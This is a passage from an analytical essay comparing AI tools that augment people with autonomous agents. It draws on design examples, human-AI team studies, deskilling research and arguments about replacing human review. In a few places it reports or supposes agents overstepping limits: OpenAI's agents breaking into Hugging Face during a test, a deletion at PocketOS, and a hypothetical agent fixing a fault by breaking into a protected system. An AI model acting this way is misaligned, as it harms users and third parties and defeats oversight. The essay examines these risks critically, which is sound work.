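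Their main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to draw letters from only 40. To make a font bolder, the tool averages each of the 40 numbers over some bold fonts, subtracts the average for some ordinary ones, and adds part of the difference to the font's own number. Suppose one number averages 0.9 in the bold fonts and 0.4 in the ordinary ones. Adding half the difference would raise it by 0.25, and the tool would adjust the other 39 the same way. The user can create a new control by picking different examples, such as fonts with and without serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters).

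Thickening every stroke equally would fill in the hole in a capital A. The tool lowers the crossbar to keep the hole open, as professional designers do, because the network learned that pattern in training. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb such operations and start to think with them. They admitted that the results were crude (many of the capital Qs had no tail) and that the principle of keeping the hole open remained implicit in the network.

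The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft and disagreed. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) asked whether the tool gave its user knowledge of the principle or only the bolded font. He held that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if they come away understanding the subject better. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay's comparison of a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's muscles, with a car, which lets them wither.

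The objection works against the typeface tool, since a user can move the bolding control all day without learning why the hole matters. But it doesn't apply to every tool. A machine that converted the figures from Licklider's six experiments would have taught him no arithmetic, but he would have understood speech and noise sooner. The user only needs to understand the part they have to judge. An abacus meets even the strict version of the objection because, according to *Cognitive Artifacts*, people can internalise it and then think better even when they aren't using it.

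Carter and Nielsen also warn against making these tools too easy. An interface that feels immediately familiar is probably built from ideas its user already has. When the physicist Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions in 1948, he baffled an audience that had just praised a more conventional method, but physicists later found the diagrams more powerful.

### Critics, questions and branches

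A writer can do all the writing and use AI only to criticise it. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a tool that analyses the logic of a user's argument and asks Socratic questions about it. If a draft said that a new road was dangerous because accidents had risen since it opened, such a tool might ask whether traffic had risen too. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) tailor the criticism to a particular field. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) presents a journaling tool, Actor's Note, that responds to the user's writing with questions instead of draft text. Kang calls this "generative refusal".

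Designers of such critics have to decide when the critic should interrupt. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had 16 people spend a week with AI partners that offered suggestions unprompted. The participants set each partner's role and how proactive it should be, and they valued suggestions that did not tell them what to do. Microsoft Research's *Tools for Thought* (2024, since updated), a project page, describes the general difficulty that people get frustrated when there is too much friction and ignore it when there is too little.

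Microsoft's meeting prototypes show that a tool can also affect the goal itself. One prompts organisers and attendees to say what they want from a meeting before it starts, and some of those who tried it restructured or cancelled the meeting. Another, CoExplorer, drafts the goal and agenda from the calendar invitation, then lets people vote on what matters. CoExplorer is less work for everyone, but people who only adjust a machine's draft have given up part of the goal-setting that Licklider reserved for humans.

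In other designs, the AI writes but a person makes choices throughout. Microsoft's Promptions adds checkboxes and other controls to a chatbot so the user can steer the answer without rewriting the request. *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as janus, takes this furthest by proposing that researchers extend their own thinking with language models trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. In an interface called Loom, the researcher generates several continuations of a passage, follows one, then goes back to prune bad branches and start new ones.

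Suppose a writer using Loom picks from five continuations at each of eight points. They read 40 short passages and select one of 5⁸, or 390,625, possible texts. They have far more influence over the result than someone who picks from five finished drafts, even though the model writes every word in both cases.

| Design | Sets the goal | Generates options | Chooses | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
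| Critic of a draft | Writer | Writer, after the system's objections | Writer | Writer |
| Journal that asks questions | Writer | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Typeface tool | Designer | System, in directions the designer defines | Designer | System draws the letters |
| Chatbot with checkboxes | User | System | User picks the settings | System writes the answer |
| Loom | Writer | Model | Writer, every few lines | Model writes, writer prunes |

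Kees and janus contrast their "cyborg", in which "the human is the only one steering", with a genie, to which a person hands over all the steering. They wanted to speed up AI safety research without making agents more capable. They thought work on oracles would fail at this because a good oracle needs nearly all the abilities of an agent.

They acknowledged that most of the evidence for the plan was anecdotal, and that tools that sped up safety research could speed up other AI research too. They also found it hard to imagine a system becoming much more useful without becoming more like an agent. Designers can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and launcher, but they soon gain more by letting it correct its own course. The equivalent for Loom would be to record which branches people choose and train a model to choose them, so the tool would have collected the data needed to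 replace it with an agent.

### Should this patient take the drug?

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a 74-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and weak kidneys should take a drug that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. There are 40 relevant studies. The figures that follow are invented.

In the delegated version, she gives an AI system the patient's record and asks whether to prescribe. The system reads the studies and answers that she should not, because the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit. She follows the advice, so the system has made the choice even though it took no action itself.

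In the augmented version, she starts by asking the patient what he fears most, and he says a stroke. She asks the system to put the 40 studies in a table, convert their results to the same measure and mark the ones that included people with weak kidneys. Three did, and they suggest that among 1,000 patients like him, the drug would prevent 20 strokes a year and cause 25 serious bleeds. She asks what the bleeding figure depends on, and learns that it assumes he takes ibuprofen, which is on his record, but he told her last week that he had stopped. Without ibuprofen, the figure falls to 12. She asks for the best case against prescribing, and the system points out that all three studies were small. She and the patient decide to try the drug and review it in three months.

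| What the doctor knows at the end | After delegation | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not prescribe | None; she and the patient decided |
| Benefit and harm per 1,000 patients a year | Harm is greater | 20 strokes prevented, 12 bleeds caused |
| What would change the answer | Unknown | Ibuprofen, or a larger study |
| Whose priorities decided it | Unknown | The patient's |

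The last row could matter even if the record had been correct. If the patient thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed, preventing 20 strokes outweighs causing 25 bleeds. The delegated system had to weigh strokes against bleeds, and neither the patient nor the doctor saw it do so.

A better agent would have asked about the ibuprofen and his priorities, and a tired doctor might have skimmed the table. Augmentation also took her perhaps half an hour instead of two minutes. It was worth the time here because she and the patient knew things the system did not. When the system already has all the relevant facts and everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, she would gain much less from seeing the evidence.

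The design choices that helped her are easy to copy. She stated what mattered before she saw an answer, the system showed the evidence in a form she could question, and it gave her an opposing case when she asked.

### Collaboration and bargaining power

After delegating, the doctor could only follow the advice or overrule it. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) argues that radiologists had the same problem with CheXpert, an AI tool for reading scans. Its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. CheXpert couldn't take in the patient's history, and the radiologists couldn't discuss a disagreement with it.

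David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws. Automation tools replace their users' expertise, so they have to work almost perfectly, while collaboration tools add to that expertise and can be useful even if they sometimes fail. Autor and Manyika argue that tools that try to automate a task and fall short tend to be bad collaboration tools as well.

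Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The startled pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, stalled an aircraft they could have kept in the air. Autor and Manyika compare the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot doesn't have to take over, because they are already flying the plane.

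Autor and Manyika's case for collaboration is an argument against unreliable automation. They themselves say that collaborating with a lift would be ridiculous, and they think cars may one day need no drivers. Their case therefore weakens, one task at a time, as AI becomes reliable.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people whose work is indispensable can insist on a share of what they help produce, and on a say in politics. If machines can replace them, they depend on whoever owns the machines, and the owners can use the political power that comes with their wealth to block any redistribution. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they can pass for people. His argument gets stronger as automation improves.

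Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating people creates less wealth than helping them do new things. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work of his time, including pottery, herding and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but nothing like modern medicine. The example assumes that machines only repeat the tasks people already do. This part of the argument wouldn't apply to an AI that could invent new medicines by itself, though the part about power still would.

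He blames the bias towards automation on incentives. Researchers find human skills a convenient target for machines to match, managers see wages as their largest cost, and American tax law favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

But augmentation doesn't always protect jobs. If a tool lets each radiologist read twice as many scans and demand for scans rises by only 20%, a hospital group that employed 100 radiologists needs 60. Brynjolfsson gives the jet engine as an example of the opposite. It made pilots far more productive, but air travel increased so much that airlines hired more of them. He concedes that telling the two kinds of technology apart "can be trickier in practice", and prefers training and tax incentives to rules about particular technologies.

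### When people accept nearly everything

All these designs assume that the person really chooses, but Licklider foresaw cases in which this would be hard to tell. If a person and a computer both look up precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it is unclear who contributed what. In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which AI writes an office worker's emails, reports and slides, and the worker becomes a "professional validator of robots' opinions".

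Suppose two editors each accept 98 of a tool's 100 suggestions. One reads them all and rejects the two that are wrong, while the other clicks "accept" without reading and rejects two by accident. Both have the same acceptance rate, but a one-line program that always answers "yes" could replace the second editor with no loss. The second editor plays the same role as Tallinn's master program. Kees and janus likewise doubted that requiring a person's approval is enough to stop a system from being an agent.

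A manager could tell the editors apart by planting ten suggestions known to be wrong. The first editor might catch nine and the second none. This tests only for mistakes someone thought to plant, and small changes of meaning are harder to catch. *Adversarial Co-Thinking* (2026) warns that even when a writer asks for a narrow edit, a model may soften a claim or shift its emphasis, and the writer can't see how it decided to. An editor could approve 50 such changes, each for good reasons, and end up with an article that argues something slightly different from what its author believed.

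## Do people think and work better with AI tools?

An editor who accepts 98 of a tool's 100 suggestions might be using it well or adding nothing. To find out, we would have to compare the finished work with what the editor and the tool would each have produced alone. Hundreds of experiments have compared people who use AI with people who don't, but far fewer have also tested the AI by itself. Testing the AI alone matters for the case for tools because people can gain a great deal from an AI and still do worse than the AI would alone.

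### Better than a person alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

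Most of the AI in that earlier analysis was older software that sorted or predicted things. The same researchers have since built a version that covers only generative AI, which writes text or code. AI agents search for new papers and extract the figures, so the results update as papers appear. In the October 2026 run, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it.

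Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The gap looks wider than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the experiments differ, so this isn't evidence that teams have got worse. Still, better AI has not closed the gap. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

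In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Teams did slightly better than the person or the AI alone at creating things such as text and images, but that result came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The AI's explanations made no clear difference in 2024. In the 2026 analysis, both explanations and dividing a task between the person and the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these are correlations. Experimenters who divide up the work may also tend to choose tasks that suit it.

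### How a team loses to its better member

Suppose a doctor and an AI diagnose the same 100 patients separately. The AI gets 80 right and the doctor gets 65. The doctor then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision.

| Who was right alone | Patients | What the doctor does with the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | Agrees | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Accepts it 15 times, overrules it 10 times | 15 |
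| Only the doctor | 10 | Overrules it 4 times, accepts it 6 times | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Ends up wrong either way | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 74 |

With the AI's help, she got nine more patients right than she did alone, because she accepted correct advice 15 times and wrong advice six times. But the team got six fewer right than the AI alone, because she overruled correct advice ten times and wrong advice only four times. A person with the final say does better than the AI alone only if they overrule wrong advice more often than correct advice. If she had always known whether to trust herself or the AI, the team would have got 90 patients right.

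Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, always knowing whether to trust themselves or the AI would have raised their accuracy to about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The people identifying birds achieved most of that possible gain. The people judging reviews were less accurate with the AI's help than the AI was alone, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

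The pattern held across the 2024 analysis. Teams beat both people and the AI by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was better. This weakens the hope that human review will keep working as AI improves, because a better AI will outperform people on more tasks.

### Radiologists and CheXpert

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the combination goes wrong. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For some patients, the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and for others they also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from CheXpert, or both. Some radiologists diagnosed the same patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier predictions.

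Autor and Manyika cited this study against CheXpert. The radiologists gained nothing on average from CheXpert's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The clinical history did help them, so they had useful information to add but failed to combine it with the AI's predictions.

The radiologists weren't ignoring the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a radiologist combines the two sources:

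final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own information)

Separate pieces of evidence add up when written as log-odds. An ideal reasoner would set b and d to 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view (b was smaller than d), and they wrongly treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same image.

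For example, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's evidence is also 4 to 1, but it comes entirely from the same shadow, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. Counting the shadow twice gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Even giving the AI half weight gives 8 to 1, or 89%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting a good adviser only wastes some of the advice. Double counting is worse because it can leave the radiologist less accurate than without the AI.

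They then calculated who should read each case, given these mistakes and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who could not see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, it would be worth having them work with the AI on many more cases. The participants had studied the AI's track record and 50 worked examples beforehand, so a short introduction is evidently not enough to teach this skill.

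The study treated the average judgment of five chest specialists as the right answer, and specialists can be wrong. CheXpert also dates from 2019 and gives probabilities without reasons. A system that showed which part of the image mattered might make double counting easier to notice.

### An AI that asks for the history itself

The radiologists' main advantage over CheXpert was the clinical history, and newer systems can request it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnostic system simulates a panel of clinicians who decide together what to do next. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first chooses questions about the patient's history and physical exam findings. It then orders tests, analyzes the results and orders more tests if needed, revising its working diagnosis throughout.

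Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early account of the work, explains how the researchers turned each published case into a series of steps in which a doctor or an AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, the system was right in 83% of the cases. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, and physicians 47%.

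The patients were simulated, and the results don't cover treatment or recovery. The physicians also worked alone, but a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this unusual. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The scores compare the AI with physicians, so they don't show how well a physician would do with the AI's help. By a rough calculation, if the two made unrelated mistakes on the hard cases, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 of every 100, and the reverse would be true in about six. A physician who disagreed with the AI would therefore be wrong far more often than right, and would need a very good way of recognising the six exceptions.

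The gap was smaller in a separate study of emergency patients, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. By the same rough calculation, only the physician would be right in about 18 cases in 100, so a person could add much more here.

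One way to collect that contribution is to combine the doctor's diagnosis with the AI's, instead of asking the doctor to judge the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. The researchers pooled diagnoses that people and AI models had made separately. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. If three diagnosers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%. Nobody in a pooled group has to decide when to trust the machine, so the radiologists' two errors can't occur. But a doctor whose opinion counts as one vote no longer makes the decision, so pooling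 differs considerably from the augmentation that Licklider and Engelbart wanted.

### What happened to people in advanced chess

Chess players have already worked with computers as they improved over many years. A year after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov played the first prominent match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs using ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. For years, people cited their win as proof that a person and a computer together would outplay either alone.

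Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human's role in human-computer chess teams changed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs were playing most of the game, and even people who weren't grandmasters added a great deal by choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People then mostly limited themselves to preparing openings for their programs before the game.

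The counting example shows why the change can come quickly. Suppose the AI improves until it is right on 98 of the 100 patients, while the doctor still gets 65. She might now be right where the AI is wrong on only one patient, and wrong where the AI is right on 34. If she catches the one but wrongly overrules the AI on two of the 34, the team does worse than the AI alone. Her skill hasn't changed, but her old habit of overruling the AI now causes more errors than it prevents.

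People could eventually stop adding value to AI diagnosis, as they did in chess. Diagnosis usually has a right answer, and systems like MAI-DxO can now ask for much of the information that used to give doctors an advantage. But a medical record, unlike a chessboard, doesn't contain everything that matters. For example, it may still list ibuprofen that the patient stopped taking last week. A person who knows such facts will keep adding value until someone records them or the system can ask for them.

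Choosing a treatment also differs from chess because people disagree about the goal. Everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate, but patients weigh strokes against bleeds differently, even with accurate estimates of both risks. If other fields follow chess, people may lose the job of checking each decision sooner than the job of choosing the goals.

Aviation gives mixed evidence. Branwen argues that human error now causes the great majority of airline accidents and that it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. But accident records don't include the flights that pilots saved. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with a head-up display than when they leave the landing to automation. On these measures, pilots with a good tool did better than automation, even though autopilots had been routine for decades.

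### Learning with an AI that gives answers

Nearly all these experiments measure how well people do while they have AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish how using AI affects learning or skill, which matters if people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (*PNAS*, 2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Each class practised maths with only their notes and textbook, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutor version set up to give hints without revealing the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

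| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often asked it for the solution, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor version prevented this harm, but despite their higher practice scores, its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had never had AI. The tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common errors, so both better information and the hints contributed to those practice scores. The trial covered one school and the exam came straight after the practice, so the results are weak evidence of what pupils would remember a year later.

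Adults learning on the job can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

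People who had the assistant write the code tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, tended to do much better. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these habits, so the second group may have learned more because they were more curious. The experiment was also small and lasted about an hour. Still, the skill that suffered most was finding errors, which is what programmers most need to do when agents write the code.

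The wider evidence on education is thin. A Stanford review, reported by Education Week in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. In those, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. The Turkish trial fits this pattern. A school that buys an AI tutor because of pupils' homework scores would be relying on the same measure that misled the pupils in that trial.

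### Losing a skill that someone already has

Experienced people may be at risk too. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

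A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't prove that the AI caused it, because doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI or avoid it, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below the earlier rate without it. Either the loss of skill outweighed the help from the AI, or something else lowered the rate in both groups.

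If loss of skill is the explanation, it appeared within months, in doctors who were still doing nearly half of the study's examinations unaided. That would suggest that occasional practice without the machine may not be enough to prevent it. A head-up display avoids the problem because the pilot never stops flying. A comparable tool for colonoscopy might wait until the doctor had inspected a section before marking anything they had missed, so that they kept searching. The Polish study did not test such a design.

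Beginners are a harder problem because they have no skill to preserve yet. Autor and Manyika observe that experts tend to use chatbots to try out ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles and lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer. They also warn that AI is taking over the junior tasks that research assistants and surgical trainees used to learn from. A law firm that replaces its senior lawyers' assistants with AI might get good results for ten years, then have nobody able to check the AI when those lawyers retire.

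### When is a person worth keeping?

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers help by recording what the AI recommended, what the person decided and which turned out to be right. If reviewers overrule the AI wrongly more often than rightly, the organisation could give them information the AI lacks, teach them where it fails, or hide its answer until they have given their own. If none of that works, Agarwal and colleagues' calculation suggests splitting the cases between people and the AI. But letting the AI decide a case alone is delegation, even if only of one narrow decision. So on routine tasks with clear answers, the evidence on performance increasingly favours some of the delegation that advocates of tool AI warn against.

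A human reviewer can still be worth keeping even if she lowers average accuracy. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a company's systems, and one of them would destroy records worth £100,000. A reviewer wrongly blocks five harmless changes, at a cost of £100 each, and has an even chance of stopping the bad one. She makes more mistakes than the agent would have made alone, but she prevents an expected loss of £50,000 at a cost of £500 plus her time. Experiments that count every wrong answer equally would not measure this benefit, and few of them include a disaster.

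The even chance depends on her still knowing what a dangerous change looks like after months in which almost every proposal was fine. The maths trial found that a tool can avoid harming its users' learning, and the results for programmers who asked for explanations suggest that people can partly protect themselves. Both took effort that the plain chatbot did not require. If a company pays reviewers by the number of changes they clear, they will probably use the tool in the quickest way, and they will slowly get worse at the one part of the job that the agent can't do for them.

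## What is lost by choosing tools over agents?

A reviewer who checks 1,000 changes to catch one disaster also delays the other 999. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first written in 2016, argues that such delays will push people to replace tools with agents, and that agents will become more intelligent than tools. If both arguments are right, people who stick to tools will have slower and less intelligent AI.

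### How much time does review cost?

People usually want a result more than advice about how to get it, and a tool leaves the rest of the work to its user. Branwen's examples include a driver who wants to reach the destination rather than have good directions, and an investor who wants money rather than a stock tip.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much that remaining work matters. If a share r of a job stays as slow as before and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

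1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

times faster. Suppose a report takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to check it. If an AI does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster, that part takes 5.4 minutes. The whole job takes 65.4 minutes instead of 600, so it is about 9.2 times faster. Even an AI that worked instantly could not make it more than ten times faster.

| Share of the job spent on review | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest is instant |
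|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Before the AI, skipping the check would have saved one hour in ten. Now it would cut the job from 65 minutes to five. The temptation to drop the reviewer grows as the AI improves, even if she is as useful as ever. Branwen expects that people will sometimes replace her with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

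Firms in high-frequency trading compete to react first. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double a firm's speed. Branwen was not surprised that Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, because a firm that kept enough people in the process to stop such losses would have been too slow to make money.

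The company can reduce the delay by having ten reviewers check ten reports at once, although each report still takes as long and the company pays ten salaries. A reviewer could also check only the steps that matter. If those are one in 20, her hour becomes three minutes and the report is finished about 71 times faster than before. But someone or something has to pick out those steps, and the tests of overreach showed that agents don't reliably do this.

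Human review also adds little delay when another part of the job is slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Suppose finding a drug takes two years and testing it takes six. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from eight years to six, and a month of human review would add only 1.4% to those six years.

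### Who pays for the mistakes?

Companies that pay for their agents' errors have a reason to keep reviewers. Suppose review costs £30 a job and prevents a £50,000 mistake that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 jobs. Review then saves £50 a job on average, so it is worth paying for. But if £40,000 of the damage would fall on other people, the company saves only £10 a job and does better without the reviewer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

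Some companies seem to have become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Among organisations that tested their AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

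The August survey had only 140 self-selected respondents, a different group from those who answered in July, and it didn't establish why opinions had changed. Still, it counts against the idea that competition pushes companies steadily towards less review.

### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

Branwen's less obvious argument is that being able to act can make a system more intelligent. Such a system can look for information it lacks, instead of learning only from whatever data its makers happened to collect.

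For example, a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works. She knows that the highest dose works, and that every dose above the lowest effective one also works. She needs 999 tests to be sure of the answer if she has to choose them all in advance. If she can use each result to choose the next test, she needs only ten, because each test can halve the remaining range. Branwen cites similar results in machine learning, where a system that picks its own examples can in some cases reach the same accuracy with far fewer examples.

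The essay finds the same advantage at several levels. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard question, and which examples to train on. It can also help design its successor and run experiments in the outside world. Some skills seem to need such experiments. A robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would contain hardly any successes to learn from. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and adjust.

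Branwen also argues that letting systems explore can make them safer. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their behavior contain few examples of those mistakes. A driving program trained only on careful drivers might have no examples of skids to learn from, and could give terrible advice about one.

One reply is that most of these choices can take place inside a computer, before anyone uses the system. A program that selects its own training images can still only label photographs when someone uses it. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but its owners could have used the finished system only to suggest moves. Branwen's essay treats tool AI as a system that learns from data it is given, but if a tool is instead defined as a system that leaves decisions and actions to people, it could learn in any of these ways. Some of the experiments don't require autonomy either, since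 the chemist could ask a tool for each of her ten tests and approve them one at a time. Nobody could approve a million tests this way.

Language models also showed that a system can learn many skills from prediction alone. The developers of the early chatbots used nearly all their computing power to train a network to predict existing text, and comparatively little to turn it into an assistant. The result could translate, write code and answer questions about law without having run any experiments. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to separate knowledge from action much more fully.

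Training by trial and error gives a system the skills of an agent, even if its owner uses it only for advice. A model that has learned to search the web, run code and correct its own mistakes remains a tool only because the software around it limits what it can do.

### An agent that sits still

Branwen argues that agents are at least as capable as tools, and calls the proof trivial. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting helps.

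Adding options can't lower the highest achievable score. But the score is usually a proxy for what people want, and an added option might score well and still do harm.

| Option | Who can take it | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to fix the fault | Tool or agent | 5 | 5 |
| Fix the fault | Agent | 8 | 8 |
| Fix it by breaking into a protected system | Agent | 9 | −50 |

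An agent that maximises the score takes the third option, which scores higher than the tool but is a disaster for the user. An agent that usually takes the second option might still be worth having. If it took the third option one time in 20, its average value would be 5.1, slightly better than the tool's 5. If it did so one time in 10, its average would fall to 2.2.

The proof also treats an agent that can refrain from acting as equivalent to a system that can't act. The two are very different for a user who can't predict what the agent will do, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

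### How widely do companies use agents?

In McKinsey's 2026 survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents that write software. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries and is not a count of all firms.

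The financial returns have been slower to appear. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had had any effect on their organisation's earnings, about the same share as in 2025, although 80% thought it had made them personally more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries about AI of every kind. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Branwen's economic argument predicts that companies with agents will leave the others behind. These surveys don't show that yet, but they may be too early, because both date from the first half of 2026 and agents have improved a great deal since.

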